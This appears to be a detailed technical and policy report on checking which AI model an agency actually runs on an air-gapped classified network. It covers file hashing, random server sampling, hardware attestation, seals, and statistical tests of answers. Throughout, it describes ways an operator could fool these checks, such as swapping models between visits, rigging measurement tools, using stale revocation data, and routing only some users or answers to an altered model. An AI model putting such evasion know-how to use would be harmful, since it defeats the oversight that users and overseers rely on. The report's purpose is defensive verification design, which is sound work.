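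Google sells cloud computing as well as models, so it may see more than Anthropic if it also runs the machines. Its cleared administrators could then have routine access to the files. But Google would then be one of the operator's contractors, with a duty to follow the agency's instructions. An administrator who loaded a retrained model on the agency's orders would be doing the job properly. An outsider therefore couldn't treat Google's word as an independent check on the operator. Microsoft, which builds models and sells cloud services to the government, could be in the same position.

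### Knowledge of the model and the risk of a private veto

The best reason to involve developers is that they understand their models better than customers do. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing how its models behave and where they fail. The same knowledge would help an inspector choose test questions or judge whether a change in the answers matters.

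The government's own arguments support this. Huamani (2026) reported that its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. At the appeal hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were explaining why the department might distrust a supplier. But an agency that can't fully evaluate a model also can't be sure it would notice the effects of retraining by its own contractor, whereas the developer might notice them.

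The main objection is that access could give a private company a veto over military decisions. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. As evidence, Michael cited a negotiating session in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if the call worked as Michael described, a commander would have reason to object, because nobody elected Anthropic and its executives might know very little about the operation.

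People outside the department share some of this concern. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a product the military depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Lawfare concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allows, but agreed that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

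A developer's commercial interests could also distort what it reports. A company with a contract worth up to $200 million has a reason to overlook a change that its customer wanted. A company suing its customer might exaggerate the importance of a harmless compression of the weights. The developer might also blame the operator's retraining for a flaw that was already in the model. Any connection that lets a developer look into a classified network also gives foreign spies a reason to break into the developer.

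The veto objection is strong against a developer that can block requests or withhold permission, but much weaker against one that can only learn whether the running weights match the ones it delivered. That check needs no prompts, cannot interrupt an operation, and only has to return "match" or "no match". The department could still resist, since the act it used against Anthropic also covers the risk that a supplier will "extract data" or "surveil" a system. Applying those words to a comparison the agency itself had approved would be a stretch, but the threat of it might deter a supplier from asking for one.

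Even this narrow arrangement has a weakness if the operator takes the reading, because an administrator could compute the hash from a stored copy of the approved file while a different model answered users. The developer would still be told that the hashes match. The developer can keep the delivered weights and supply the reference hash, test questions and expected answers, but someone who works for neither the company nor the agency then has to examine the machine.

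## How would an inspector inside the network confirm which model files are running?

An inspector inside the network would compute a hash of every file that makes up the model and compare the results with a signed list of the approved files. Reading one server's files can take only a few minutes. But a match shows only that the server held the approved files when the inspector looked, and users may have been getting answers from a different model.

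American election officials already carry out inspections like this. On September 29 and 30, 2025, two specialists from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting systems, visited Cochise County, Arizona, to check that its machines held the certified software. According to the commission's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026), the reference hashes came from the laboratory that had tested the system. County staff copied the software onto USB drives and hashed it on a separate laptop while the specialists watched and noted serial numbers. The manufacturer trained the staff and gave advice but did not touch the machines. The hashes matched on all the machines checked, which were the county's 23 polling-place scanners and seven ballot-marking devices chosen at random.

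The county had asked for this visit, and the commission can make such visits only by invitation or with permission. An agency that had secretly replaced a model would be much less willing to allow an inspection.

### The signed manifest

The inspector first needs the signed manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers the hashes of a model's weights, configuration and other files. The format works with ordinary private keys, so an inspector can bring the matching public key into the building and check the signature offline. Some newer signing methods need to contact a public service, which is impossible behind an air gap.

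A valid signature doesn't show that the manifest is current. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker can substitute an older version of a model, because its signature still passes. An operator could likewise substitute an earlier approved version that answers requests the current one refuses. Before the visit, the inspector should get the number and date of the current manifest directly from whoever signed it.

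The reference hashes must also come from somewhere other than the machines being inspected. Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, reported that ES&S, a large maker of voting machines, had its technicians hash the software at the first installation and use those hashes as the standard for later checks. Any software present from the start would pass. Brian Mechler, who examines voting systems for Texas, reviewed a version of the system that used the testing laboratory's hashes instead and called this "a great improvement". For a classified model, the people who tested the approved version could compute the hashes during the tests and keep a copy that the operator cannot change.

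### Hashing a terabyte of weights

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, works through a file in small blocks. It combines the first block with a fixed starting value, combines the result with the second block, and continues to the end. The final result is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. Each step depends on the one before, so a change anywhere in the file alters the hash. The program never has to hold the whole file in memory. The checking tool in *Caleta* (2026), a paper about running models on local machines, reads about a million bytes at a time.

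Reading a terabyte of weights at 5 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds, but hashing them may take longer. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, so a terabyte could take half an hour or more. Slow storage adds to the time. Kliukovkin needed about 20 minutes to hash a 140-gigabyte file after downloading it to a modest cloud disk.

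A Merkle tree speeds up the hashing by letting many processors share the work. The program cuts the file into blocks, hashes each one separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, ran it on a graphics chip and hashed a model with 1.6 billion weights up to 269 times as fast as a standard tool on an ordinary processor. A terabyte file split into million-byte blocks makes a tree of 20 levels, so an inspector who has the reference tree can trace a mismatch to a single block in 20 steps. Differences in most blocks may mean that someone retrained or compressed the model, while differences in only a few may mean that someone edited it by hand. A tree produces a different final value from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the manifest has to state the method and the block size.

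An inspector who is short of time should check fewer servers and hash every file on each one, rather than save time by hashing a random selection of blocks. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, advise against sampling because it is least likely to find a change that affects only a few blocks. Such a change can still matter. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, they made small edits to the row of numbers for a single word, and the model then chose that word as its answer in two of three trials.

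### How many servers to check

A large deployment may run copies of the same model on hundreds of servers. Before choosing which to check, the inspector should have the operator sign a list of every server and its serial number, so that nobody can later claim that a problematic machine was never part of the system. The inspector then picks servers from the list at random. Three ten-sided dice are enough, and security staff have little reason to object to them.

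Suppose there are N servers, m of them hold a different model, and the inspector checks k. The chance of finding at least one altered server is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Liu and Tsai give the same formula for sampling parts of a file. With 500 servers, 5 of them altered, and 50 checked, it becomes

P = 1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496) ≈ 0.41

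Each fraction is the chance that one more altered server is left out of the sample, given that the earlier ones were. The inspector would probably miss all five, and would have to check about 225 servers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The times below assume that servers are read one at a time, at 200 seconds each.

| Servers checked (of 500) | Chance if 1 is altered | Chance if 5 are altered | Chance if 50 are altered | Reading time |
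|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 41% | 99.6% | 2.8 hours |
| 100 | 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | 5.6 hours |
| 225 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% | 12.5 hours |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.8 hours |

A small sample is therefore likely to detect a replacement across the whole system but can easily miss one on a few machines, which might be all an agency needs to compile files on a group of Americans. An inspector using ten devices at once could read all 500 servers in under three hours, though staff might have to take machines out of service for it. Repeated visits would also help. If the same five servers stayed altered, six separate visits of 50 servers each would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

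The operator could also send one office's requests to the altered servers and everyone else's to the approved ones. The inspector could guard against this by choosing some user accounts at random as well and tracing which servers answer their requests.

Swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which quotes a source close to Palantir saying it is "simple to swap out the models". If the inspector announced all 50 choices at the start, staff could restore the approved files on the last servers before the inspector reached them. It is safer to roll the dice for each server just before measuring it, and to bar administrators from changing any server until the visit ends.

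### Files in storage and the model in memory

A server answers questions using a copy of the weights that it may have loaded into its AI chips' memory weeks earlier, but the hash describes only the files in storage. *Caleta* warns that even if the hash matches, someone could have replaced the file between the check and the loading. An operator could even more easily leave the approved files in the expected folder and load a different model from somewhere else.

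The inspector can narrow this gap by having staff restart the server and watching it load the files that have just passed the check. It is better still if one program both checks and loads the files. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader that reads the files into memory, checks their hashes, and builds the model from those same bytes without opening the files again. Kliukovkin found that hashing a large model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so an operator could run a similar check at every start without much delay.

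The manifest would have to include the loader, since a rigged loader could report a check it never made. Inspectors also can't use a restart to learn what was in memory the day before.

Another possibility is to hash the weights directly in the chips' memory, as Gan and Ghodsi's tool does. They designed it to catch tampering before the model reaches the chip, and they assume that whoever runs the tool is honest, but on a classified network the operator runs it. *SILK* (2026) notes that someone with access to the memory can change data after the check at loading, so the hash can also go out of date. Some chips can sign a statement of what they have loaded, which would give the inspector evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the operator's software.

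### Compressed copies, adapters and prompts

An honest operator can also fail the check, because the hashes change when the operator compresses the model, often by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, or splits its files across several chips.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular compressed models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None came with a full record of the software build that produced it. The build matters because compression groups the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each, and small rounding differences can change the result. For four of the models, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. They also found a single software setting that gave identical files across the machines they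 tested, with almost no loss of quality.

A training run is hard to repeat exactly, but a cleared tester could often repeat the compression and confirm that the small file came from the approved large one. The operator would have to record the software, its settings and any data used to tune the compression. Sharif has drafted an internet standard that includes signed records for compressed models. It would be simpler for the testers to hash the compressed or split files when they approve them and add those hashes to the manifest.

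An inspector should not accept a file just because it is nearly identical to the expected one. Liu and Tsai calculated that about two million small edits to a compressed model with about 1.5 billion weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences.

The manifest also has to cover the small files around the weights. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check should cover any adapter as well as the main weights and tie the two together. Even the chat template, a short file that formats a conversation for the model, can carry a hidden instruction. The inspector therefore has to look for unlisted files as well as check the listed ones. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* requires the set of file names to match the approved list exactly, so it would stop if there were an extra adapter.

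Some settings aren't stored in a fixed file. If the system prompt is in a database that administrators can edit, the inspector has to export the text and compare it with the approved wording. A filter can be intact on the disk but switched off, so the inspector should check the settings that send requests through it, then submit a request that it should block.

### Unlisted servers and changes between visits

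The sampling formula covers only servers on the operator's list, so a server the operator leaves off cannot be chosen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from checking the computers a government has declared. Among other methods, it suggests measuring a data center's power use and comparing it with what the declared work should need. An inspector could also compare the list with purchase records and network addresses, and walk the floor reading serial numbers.

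Power meters would probably be of little use here. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for months, whereas a terabyte model can fit on one or two large servers, whose power use would be hard to notice in a big data center. The other checks work only in buildings the inspector knows about, and a special access program might keep its own machines in a room that does not appear on the inspector's plans.

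Even a perfect inventory doesn't show which models run between visits. The Pentagon can take months to approve new software, according to a former official in the Scientific American article, but someone making a secret swap would skip that process. A day's notice of an inspection would give them ample time to put the approved model back. Even an unannounced inspector might wait half an hour at the gate for an escort. An inspector with a permanent desk in the data center would avoid that delay, if the agency agreed.

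A log can cover some of the time when nobody is watching. Each time a server loads a model, its software would record the time, the serial number and the hashes of the files. Every entry would also contain a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would break the links that follow. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that whoever runs such a log can still show different versions to different readers, or present an old copy as the latest. Readers can catch this by comparing the copies they have seen.

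An inspector could check the log of model loads with pencil and paper. At the end of each visit, the inspector copies down the 64 characters of the latest hash. At the next visit, the log should still contain that hash, with the newer entries following from it. The operator then can't rewrite anything from before the last visit undetected. The operator could still load a model without writing an entry, so the inspector should compare the log with other records. For example, if a server went offline for 20 minutes one night and the log shows no model being loaded, the operator should have to explain the outage.

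### Whose laptop does the measuring?

The operator has good reason to refuse the inspector's laptop, which could bring malicious code into the network or carry secrets out. The inspector also has good reason to distrust a laptop supplied by the operator, because a rigged program can display the expected hash whatever is on the disk. Appel and Greenhalgh warn that someone who can replace the vote-counting software on a voting machine may also be able to replace the software that computes the hash. Running the check through the server's own operating system is therefore the weakest method. It is safer to start the server from a read-only disk that both sides have examined, or to remove the drive and read it on a separate machine.

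Tools can also fail by accident. In 2020, Mechler found that ES&S's hash checker reported a match even when the reference hashes were missing. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* recounted that election officials had been relying on this tool. ES&S later revised the process and demonstrated it to state officials in February 2024, according to the Texas Secretary of State.

Before measuring anything, the inspector can test the hash-checking tool on an approved file, a copy with one character changed, and a file with no reference hash. The tool should pass only the first. Guidance from the Texas Secretary of State (2023) recommends using a laptop that is reserved for testing and kept off the internet, with hashing software from an independent source and, preferably, new USB drives.

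The two sides could guard against deliberate rigging by drawing their equipment at random from a stock that both have examined, an idea familiar from research on warhead inspections. Suppose the operator supplies ten identical laptops that have never touched the network. The inspector picks one at random to use and two others for specialists to take apart. If the specialists can recognize a rigged laptop, the operator's best strategy is to rig three of the ten. This gives the operator only a 17.5% chance that the inspector uses a rigged laptop while the specialists see two clean ones, and a 53% chance that the specialists find at least one rigged laptop. After the visit, the operator keeps the laptop that read the classified disks, so no secrets leave on it.

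A matching hash reveals very little, because the inspector leaves with 64 characters that were already on the manifest. If the hash doesn't match, the agency may regard the new hash, or even the fact that the model has changed, as secret. Both sides should sign a record of the server's serial number, the time, the tool and the result, and put a copy of the unexpected files under joint seal inside the building. Without that copy, staff could restore the approved model the same evening, and a later investigator could not find out what the unapproved one did.

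## Can sealed hardware vouch for a model without an outside connection?

Sealed hardware can partly vouch for a model without an outside connection. A server with the right chips can sign a report of which model it has loaded, and a verifier inside the air gap can check that report without contacting anyone, as long as staff keep carrying in fresh data from the chip makers. This could cover the weeks between inspections, when no inspector is on site. The main weakness is that the agency under inspection keeps the server in its own building. The chip makers designed these features mainly to resist people who control a machine's software, and people who can open the machine are harder to defend against.

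### How a machine reports what it has loaded

Attestation of a running model relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. Current AMD and Intel server processors can isolate a whole operating system and its applications. Even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change the isolated memory. NVIDIA's recent AI chips extend this protection to the weights while the model answers questions.

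The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) to produce a signing key. A chain of five certificates links the key to NVIDIA, so a verifier can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

As the machine starts, it measures its own software, meaning that each stage of the start-up hashes the next before running it.

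The verifier then sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs it. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the operator can't save a good report and present it again later. Finally, the verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the number, and compares each measurement with a list of expected values.

The AI chip's own report identifies its firmware and driver but not the model, so engineers have to link the weights to the report separately. Shiina and colleagues put the hashes of the weight files in the software image that the processor measures at start-up. A loader checks the weights against those hashes before the server may use them. The researchers tested the system on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 chip and an open model with 32 billion weights.

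In the earlier example of a signed history, the approved file had the hash e65a and the secretly retrained one had c118. The approved image would contain e65a, so the loader would reject the retrained weights if the contractor replaced only the weights. If the contractor also wrote c118 into the image, the image's own hash would change, and the verifier would find a hash that isn't on its list. The contractor couldn't alter the report afterwards without the chip's signing key.

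*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a variant that might suit an agency that changes models often. The program that serves the model hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed report. The verifier can compare that hash with the manifest, and the expected value for the program stays the same when the model changes. Either way, a rigged program could report a false hash, so someone the inspector trusts has to read the source code. *Attestable Audit* assumes an open-source server for this reason, although the weights can stay secret.

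The hardware's report can cover more than the main weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes an adapter together with the base model once, at start-up, and ties the system prompt to each answer. *AttestLLM* (2025), a method for models on personal devices, instead checks a few randomly chosen layers repeatedly while the model runs. If someone has altered one layer out of 80 and each round checks four, one round would miss the change 95% of the time, but 90 rounds would all miss it only about 1% of the time. The method looks for a watermark in each layer, so someone would have to embed the watermarks before testers approved the model.

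A valid report still doesn't show that users' questions go to the machine that produced it. *KNOX* (2026) describes machines that sign a record for every answer, linking the hash of the weights to the question and the reply. An inspector could check by choosing some answers from users' files and asking for the matching records. The operator would have to explain any answer without a record.

### What the air gap cuts off

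Much of this checking normally depends on the vendor's computers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists an online service that supplies expected values, another that verifies reports, and a third that checks whether a certificate is still valid. AMD runs an online service for its processors' certificates. Staff on an air-gapped network have to bring in substitutes for all of these.

| What the verifier needs | How to bring it in | When it needs replacing |
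|---|---|---|
| Certificates for each chip | Download them on a connected computer and carry them to the server | After a firmware update |
| Expected firmware and driver values | Copy the maker's signed lists for the approved versions | When the agency updates the software or the maker withdraws a version |
| Revocation lists, which name certificates that are no longer valid | Copy the maker's newest signed list at regular intervals | Before the list expires, or as soon as the maker revokes something |
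| The verification service | Install a verifier on a computer inside the network | When the verifier's own software needs a fix |

The procedure is well documented for AMD processors. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from the security software company Anjuna, describes the steps. Staff create a file on the isolated server that lists the certificates it needs, download those certificates from AMD on a connected computer, and install them on the server. According to Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification*, staff must repeat this after every firmware update because the chip's certificate depends on the firmware version.

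Sending the file out of a classified network is the awkward step, because security officers generally review outgoing data more strictly than incoming data. An agency could collect a new server's first set of certificates before connecting it to the network, but later firmware updates would bring the problem back.

Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* also gives instructions for running a verifier at a disconnected site with Intel or AMD processors. NVIDIA's documentation for AI chips is less clear. *Integration Options* recommends a "local" verifier for air-gapped environments and lists "zero network dependencies after setup" among its benefits. But *Attestation using Local Verifier* says this verifier still gets its expected values and revocation answers from NVIDIA's cloud. Intel describes the same dependence for its own attestation service when that service uses a local NVIDIA verifier. The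 addresses of the two cloud services are configurable, so an engineer could perhaps redirect them to a server inside the network that holds copies of the data.

NVIDIA also sells a product that does this, Trust Outpost, which runs on the customer's premises and stores the expected values and revocation data there, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. *Integration Options* now rates its network dependence as "Low", up from "None" in an earlier edition. An agency could find out what dependence remains by unplugging the network cable during a trial and leaving it unplugged until the stored data expires.

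### Old revocation data

Revocation lists are the hardest part to keep current. If a chip maker learns that someone has extracted a signing key, it can revoke that key's certificate, and verifiers should then reject anything signed with it. Suppose an agency brings in a new list on the first of each month and the maker revokes a stolen key's certificate on the third. The agency's verifier would still accept the key for the next four weeks. Anyone with the key could sign a report naming the approved model while the server ran a different one.

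Anjuna's verifier partly protects against this. It rejects a revocation list that AMD did not sign, that has expired, or that is older than the one it already holds, and the whole check fails without a current list. By default, it treats a list as out of date after 24 hours. Offline customers can set a longer limit and reload the list within it, or turn the limit off and rely on AMD's expiry date. An emergency override suspends revocation checks entirely. A hospital might need that override to keep its systems running, but an inspector would need to see whether anyone had used it.

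A live reply from a revocation service can include a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which shows that the reply is new because a stored one could not contain it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains that the result from NVIDIA's tools records whether the numbers matched, so an inspector can at least tell a live reply from a stored one. Expected values have a similar problem. A page on the wiki of the IETF, which develops internet standards, notes that NVIDIA supplies these values with the date of the last update but no instruction on how long to keep them, so each site has to set its own limit.

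Expiry dates also work only if the verifier's clock is right. An operator could turn the clock back to keep using an old list. An inspector can compare the clock with a wristwatch during a visit, but a clock that the operator cannot set would be better.

The chip maker signs and publishes the lists, so an inspector could bring the latest one on a new disk instead of relying on the operator to do it. The operator could refuse the disk, but the verifier's checks would start to fail once the old list expired.

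### When the operator owns the building

Most of these designs protect customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't trust. For example, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker controls the host's operating system, network and storage. It explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. Shiina and colleagues likewise trust the hardware and its maker. On a classified network, however, the party the inspector worries about can open the server or take it to a laboratory.

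Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections in current confidential-computing products. The makers of these products usually treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). This is sensible for cloud customers, who can rely on the provider's guards to keep attackers away from the machines. An inspector of a classified network has less reason to rely on the guards, because they work for the operator or its contractor.

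Ansari argues that even a state with advanced laboratories could not afford to attack thousands of chips one by one. That is reassuring for a treaty on large training runs, but an agency that wanted to run a secret, altered model on a server or two might need to attack a few dozen chips at most.

If the agency runs the verifier and writes the list of expected values, it can add the altered image to the list, and every check will pass without any attack on the hardware. When customers run programs on infrastructure they don't trust, Red Hat tells them to install the verifier in a trusted environment and not on a cloud provider's machines. The same reasoning suggests that the verifier on a classified network should not belong to the agency that runs the model.

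The closest commercial parallel is a design NVIDIA has published for companies that install their most advanced models in customers' own data centers. To guard against the customer copying the weights, the developer delivers them encrypted and releases the key only after successful attestation. According to NVIDIA, this protects the model from the platform operator.

A developer could use an arrangement like this to confirm that its approved model had started on a genuine, correctly configured machine. But the customer could still run a different model on another server. A developer that held the key could also refuse to release it the next time a server restarted. Emil Michael accused Anthropic of having roughly this power over Claude, and the Pentagon would probably not accept any supplier having it.

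### Seals, cameras and an independent verifier

If inspectors can't prevent a determined owner from tampering with a server, they can try to make sure tampering leaves a trace. Ansari recommends this "tamper-evident" standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material.

Inspectors could put a numbered seal on a model server's case, photograph it and check it at each visit. A broken seal wouldn't show what had happened inside, but nobody should rely on the server's reports since the previous visit until a specialist has examined the server. Repairs make this harder because data centers regularly replace failed parts, and if technicians break seals every week, one more broken seal won't seem suspicious. The agency could keep a few sealed spare servers and leave the faulty ones untouched until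 an inspector can watch the repair.

Cameras could watch the server cabinets between visits. Security officers would probably agree only if the cameras pointed away from screens and the recordings stayed in the building. The recorder would need a seal too, because someone could otherwise feed it old pictures of an undisturbed room.

The most useful addition would probably be a verifier owned by a body other than the agency. It could be a small computer in a sealed case in the same data center, with its own clock and a list of expected values signed by the testers of the approved version. Every hour it would send each server a random number and store the server's signed report. It would never receive prompts or answers. An inspector could read its records during visits, so it would need no outside connection. If the agency unplugged it, the records would have a gap for those hours.

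The two sides could vet such a device by random draw, as with the inspector's laptop. The device could query only the servers on its list, so inspectors would still have to search for unlisted ones.

These measures would make a secret change riskier and slower, and they might well stop a contractor acting alone. They are weaker against an intelligence agency, which presumably employs people skilled at opening sealed containers without leaving marks. Baker and colleagues still list designing suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems.

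### Chips designed for inspection

Another approach is to build hardware on the assumption that its owner may attack it. The best-known proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a second processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the system, inside a protective enclosure, and monitors the instructions and data that pass through. It could produce records of how a model was trained or deployed. If its sensors detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

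FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components for this processor so that outsiders can check how it works. They are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early ones "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet measured how much passing all the chip's traffic through another processor would slow the system down. Some versions might not need new AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting existing machines with devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and look for activity that doesn't match what the owner has declared.

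An inspector would also have to trust the company that makes the hardware. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture a more serious threat from a state than attacks on individual chips. The worry is usually about a foreign government, but an American who wants to check the American executive has to consider whether officials could persuade a domestic chip maker to sign firmware that reports false measurements. There is no public evidence that any maker has done so. But NVIDIA, whose certificates are the basis for attesting its chips, is one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements and has a business relationship to protect.

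### How ready the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they were to practical use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no basic research, and "requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype. The ratings below are Ansari's, and the last column applies them to a classified network.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main difficulty on a classified network |
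|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Inspectors see nothing between visits |
| Attestation with commercial chips | Near-term | The operator has physical access |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D | Current chips are not built to this standard |
| Proof of what an AI chip is running, to a regulator's standard | Requires R&D | Specialists would have to vet the software that makes the report |
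| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Agencies would have to buy or modify hardware |

Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. Government data centers could move faster or slower, depending on how often they replace their machines.

NVIDIA's protections now work when a model runs on several chips at once, although the April study gives their failure to do so as one of its reasons for caution. NVIDIA's release notes for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, describe a mode that protects eight chips together, and Intel's documentation lists support for several H100 or newer B200 chips. Eight 80-gigabyte H100s hold only 640 gigabytes, however, so a terabyte model would need newer chips, compression or a second server. With two servers, the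 verifier would need a report from each and some assurance about the connection between them.

A second study, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models that are already in use. It found that 15 were based on technology that a major provider already had in production. But it rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the situation on a classified network. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgment of published papers and vendors' documents. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

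In 2025, Baker and colleagues similarly thought that states could eventually use security features in chips to verify each other's AI work, but warned that many of the necessary technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expected evidence from people inside the projects, such as whistleblowers, to be available much sooner.

None of these studies reports a trial on a classified network. Nobody has published results on how often an agency would bring in new revocation lists, whether its security officers would allow another organization's verifier into the room, or how many seals would survive a year of repairs. An agency could answer some of these questions with a pilot that uses no classified information. It could disconnect a few servers in an unclassified data center, run them for six months with an independent verifier, and pay specialists with full physical access to try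 to replace the model undetected.

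## Can test questions reveal a replaced or altered model?

Test questions can usually reveal that a different model is answering, often within a few hundred questions. They are less reliable at detecting slight alterations to the approved model, and they can easily miss a change that affects only rare requests. Their advantages over hashing are that an inspector can ask them from an ordinary user account and that they test the answers users get. A hash is computed from a file, which may not be the one producing those answers.

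### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one different answer does not prove that the model has been replaced or altered. An inspector asks the running model and a reference copy of the approved version the same question many times, then uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the inspector asks each copy 100 times to pick red, blue or green. The counts are invented.

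| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Running model | 35 | 30 | 35 |

If the two models were identical, the best estimate is that each would pick red 42.5 times, blue 30 times and green 27.5 times. For each of the six counts, the inspector squares the difference from the expected number, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results:

χ² = 2 × (7.5²/42.5 + 0²/30 + 7.5²/27.5) ≈ 6.74

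If an inspector raises the alarm whenever a test result exceeds 5.99, about 5% of tests comparing identical models will produce a false alarm. A result of 6.74 would raise the alarm.

The detection rate is the chance of an alarm when the model has changed. The table below assumes the two models' true preferences match the percentages above. The middle column shows what happens if the operator sends only a fifth of the questions to the altered model.

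| Answers from each copy | Alarm if nothing changed | Alarm if a fifth of answers are altered | Alarm if all are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 7% | 64% |
| 200 | 5% | 10% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |

An inspector who ran this test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The inspector should therefore follow any alarm with a second test, using new questions, before anyone accuses the operator.

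### Experiments on commercial services

Most of the research concerns companies that sell access to models and could save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole passages of text from two sources, checking whether answers from the same source resemble each other, position by position, more than they resemble answers from the other. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compression and hidden watermarks. It caught about three-quarters of swaps between close relatives in Meta's Llama family and every other swap to a different model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published.

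*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider could escape detection. When a compressed model supplied only a fifth of the answers, the same test did no better than chance. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's were right about half the time. Exam scores were little help, since one Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard exam before compression and 77.8% after. Asking a model its name was even less useful, because a hidden instruction could make other companies' models answer "Llama".

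Newer tests need fewer questions. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 current models five multiple-choice questions, 50 times each. They ran the calculation above on each question and combined the results so that one revealing question could outweigh four uninformative ones. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct. Each audit cost less than five cents.

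The same test also raised alarms when only the model's instructions had changed. For example, an unchanged DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the time when told to answer directly or in lowercase. An inspector would therefore have to collect the reference answers under the approved system prompt and settings. An alarm could then mean that someone had changed the weights, the prompt or a filter, and the inspector would have to find out which.

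*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that tolerates many of these differences. The auditor uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how improbable the words in each answer are. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a common shift before counting the answers that remain very improbable. False alarm rates were at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings.

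The method did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with typical user settings. It never detected the substitution when 10% of answers came from the older release, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is worrying for a classified network because a secretly retrained government model could resemble the approved version at least as closely. An agency that retrains a model to remove a refusal has no reason to change anything else, whereas a company that cheats to save money usually picks a smaller or compressed model.

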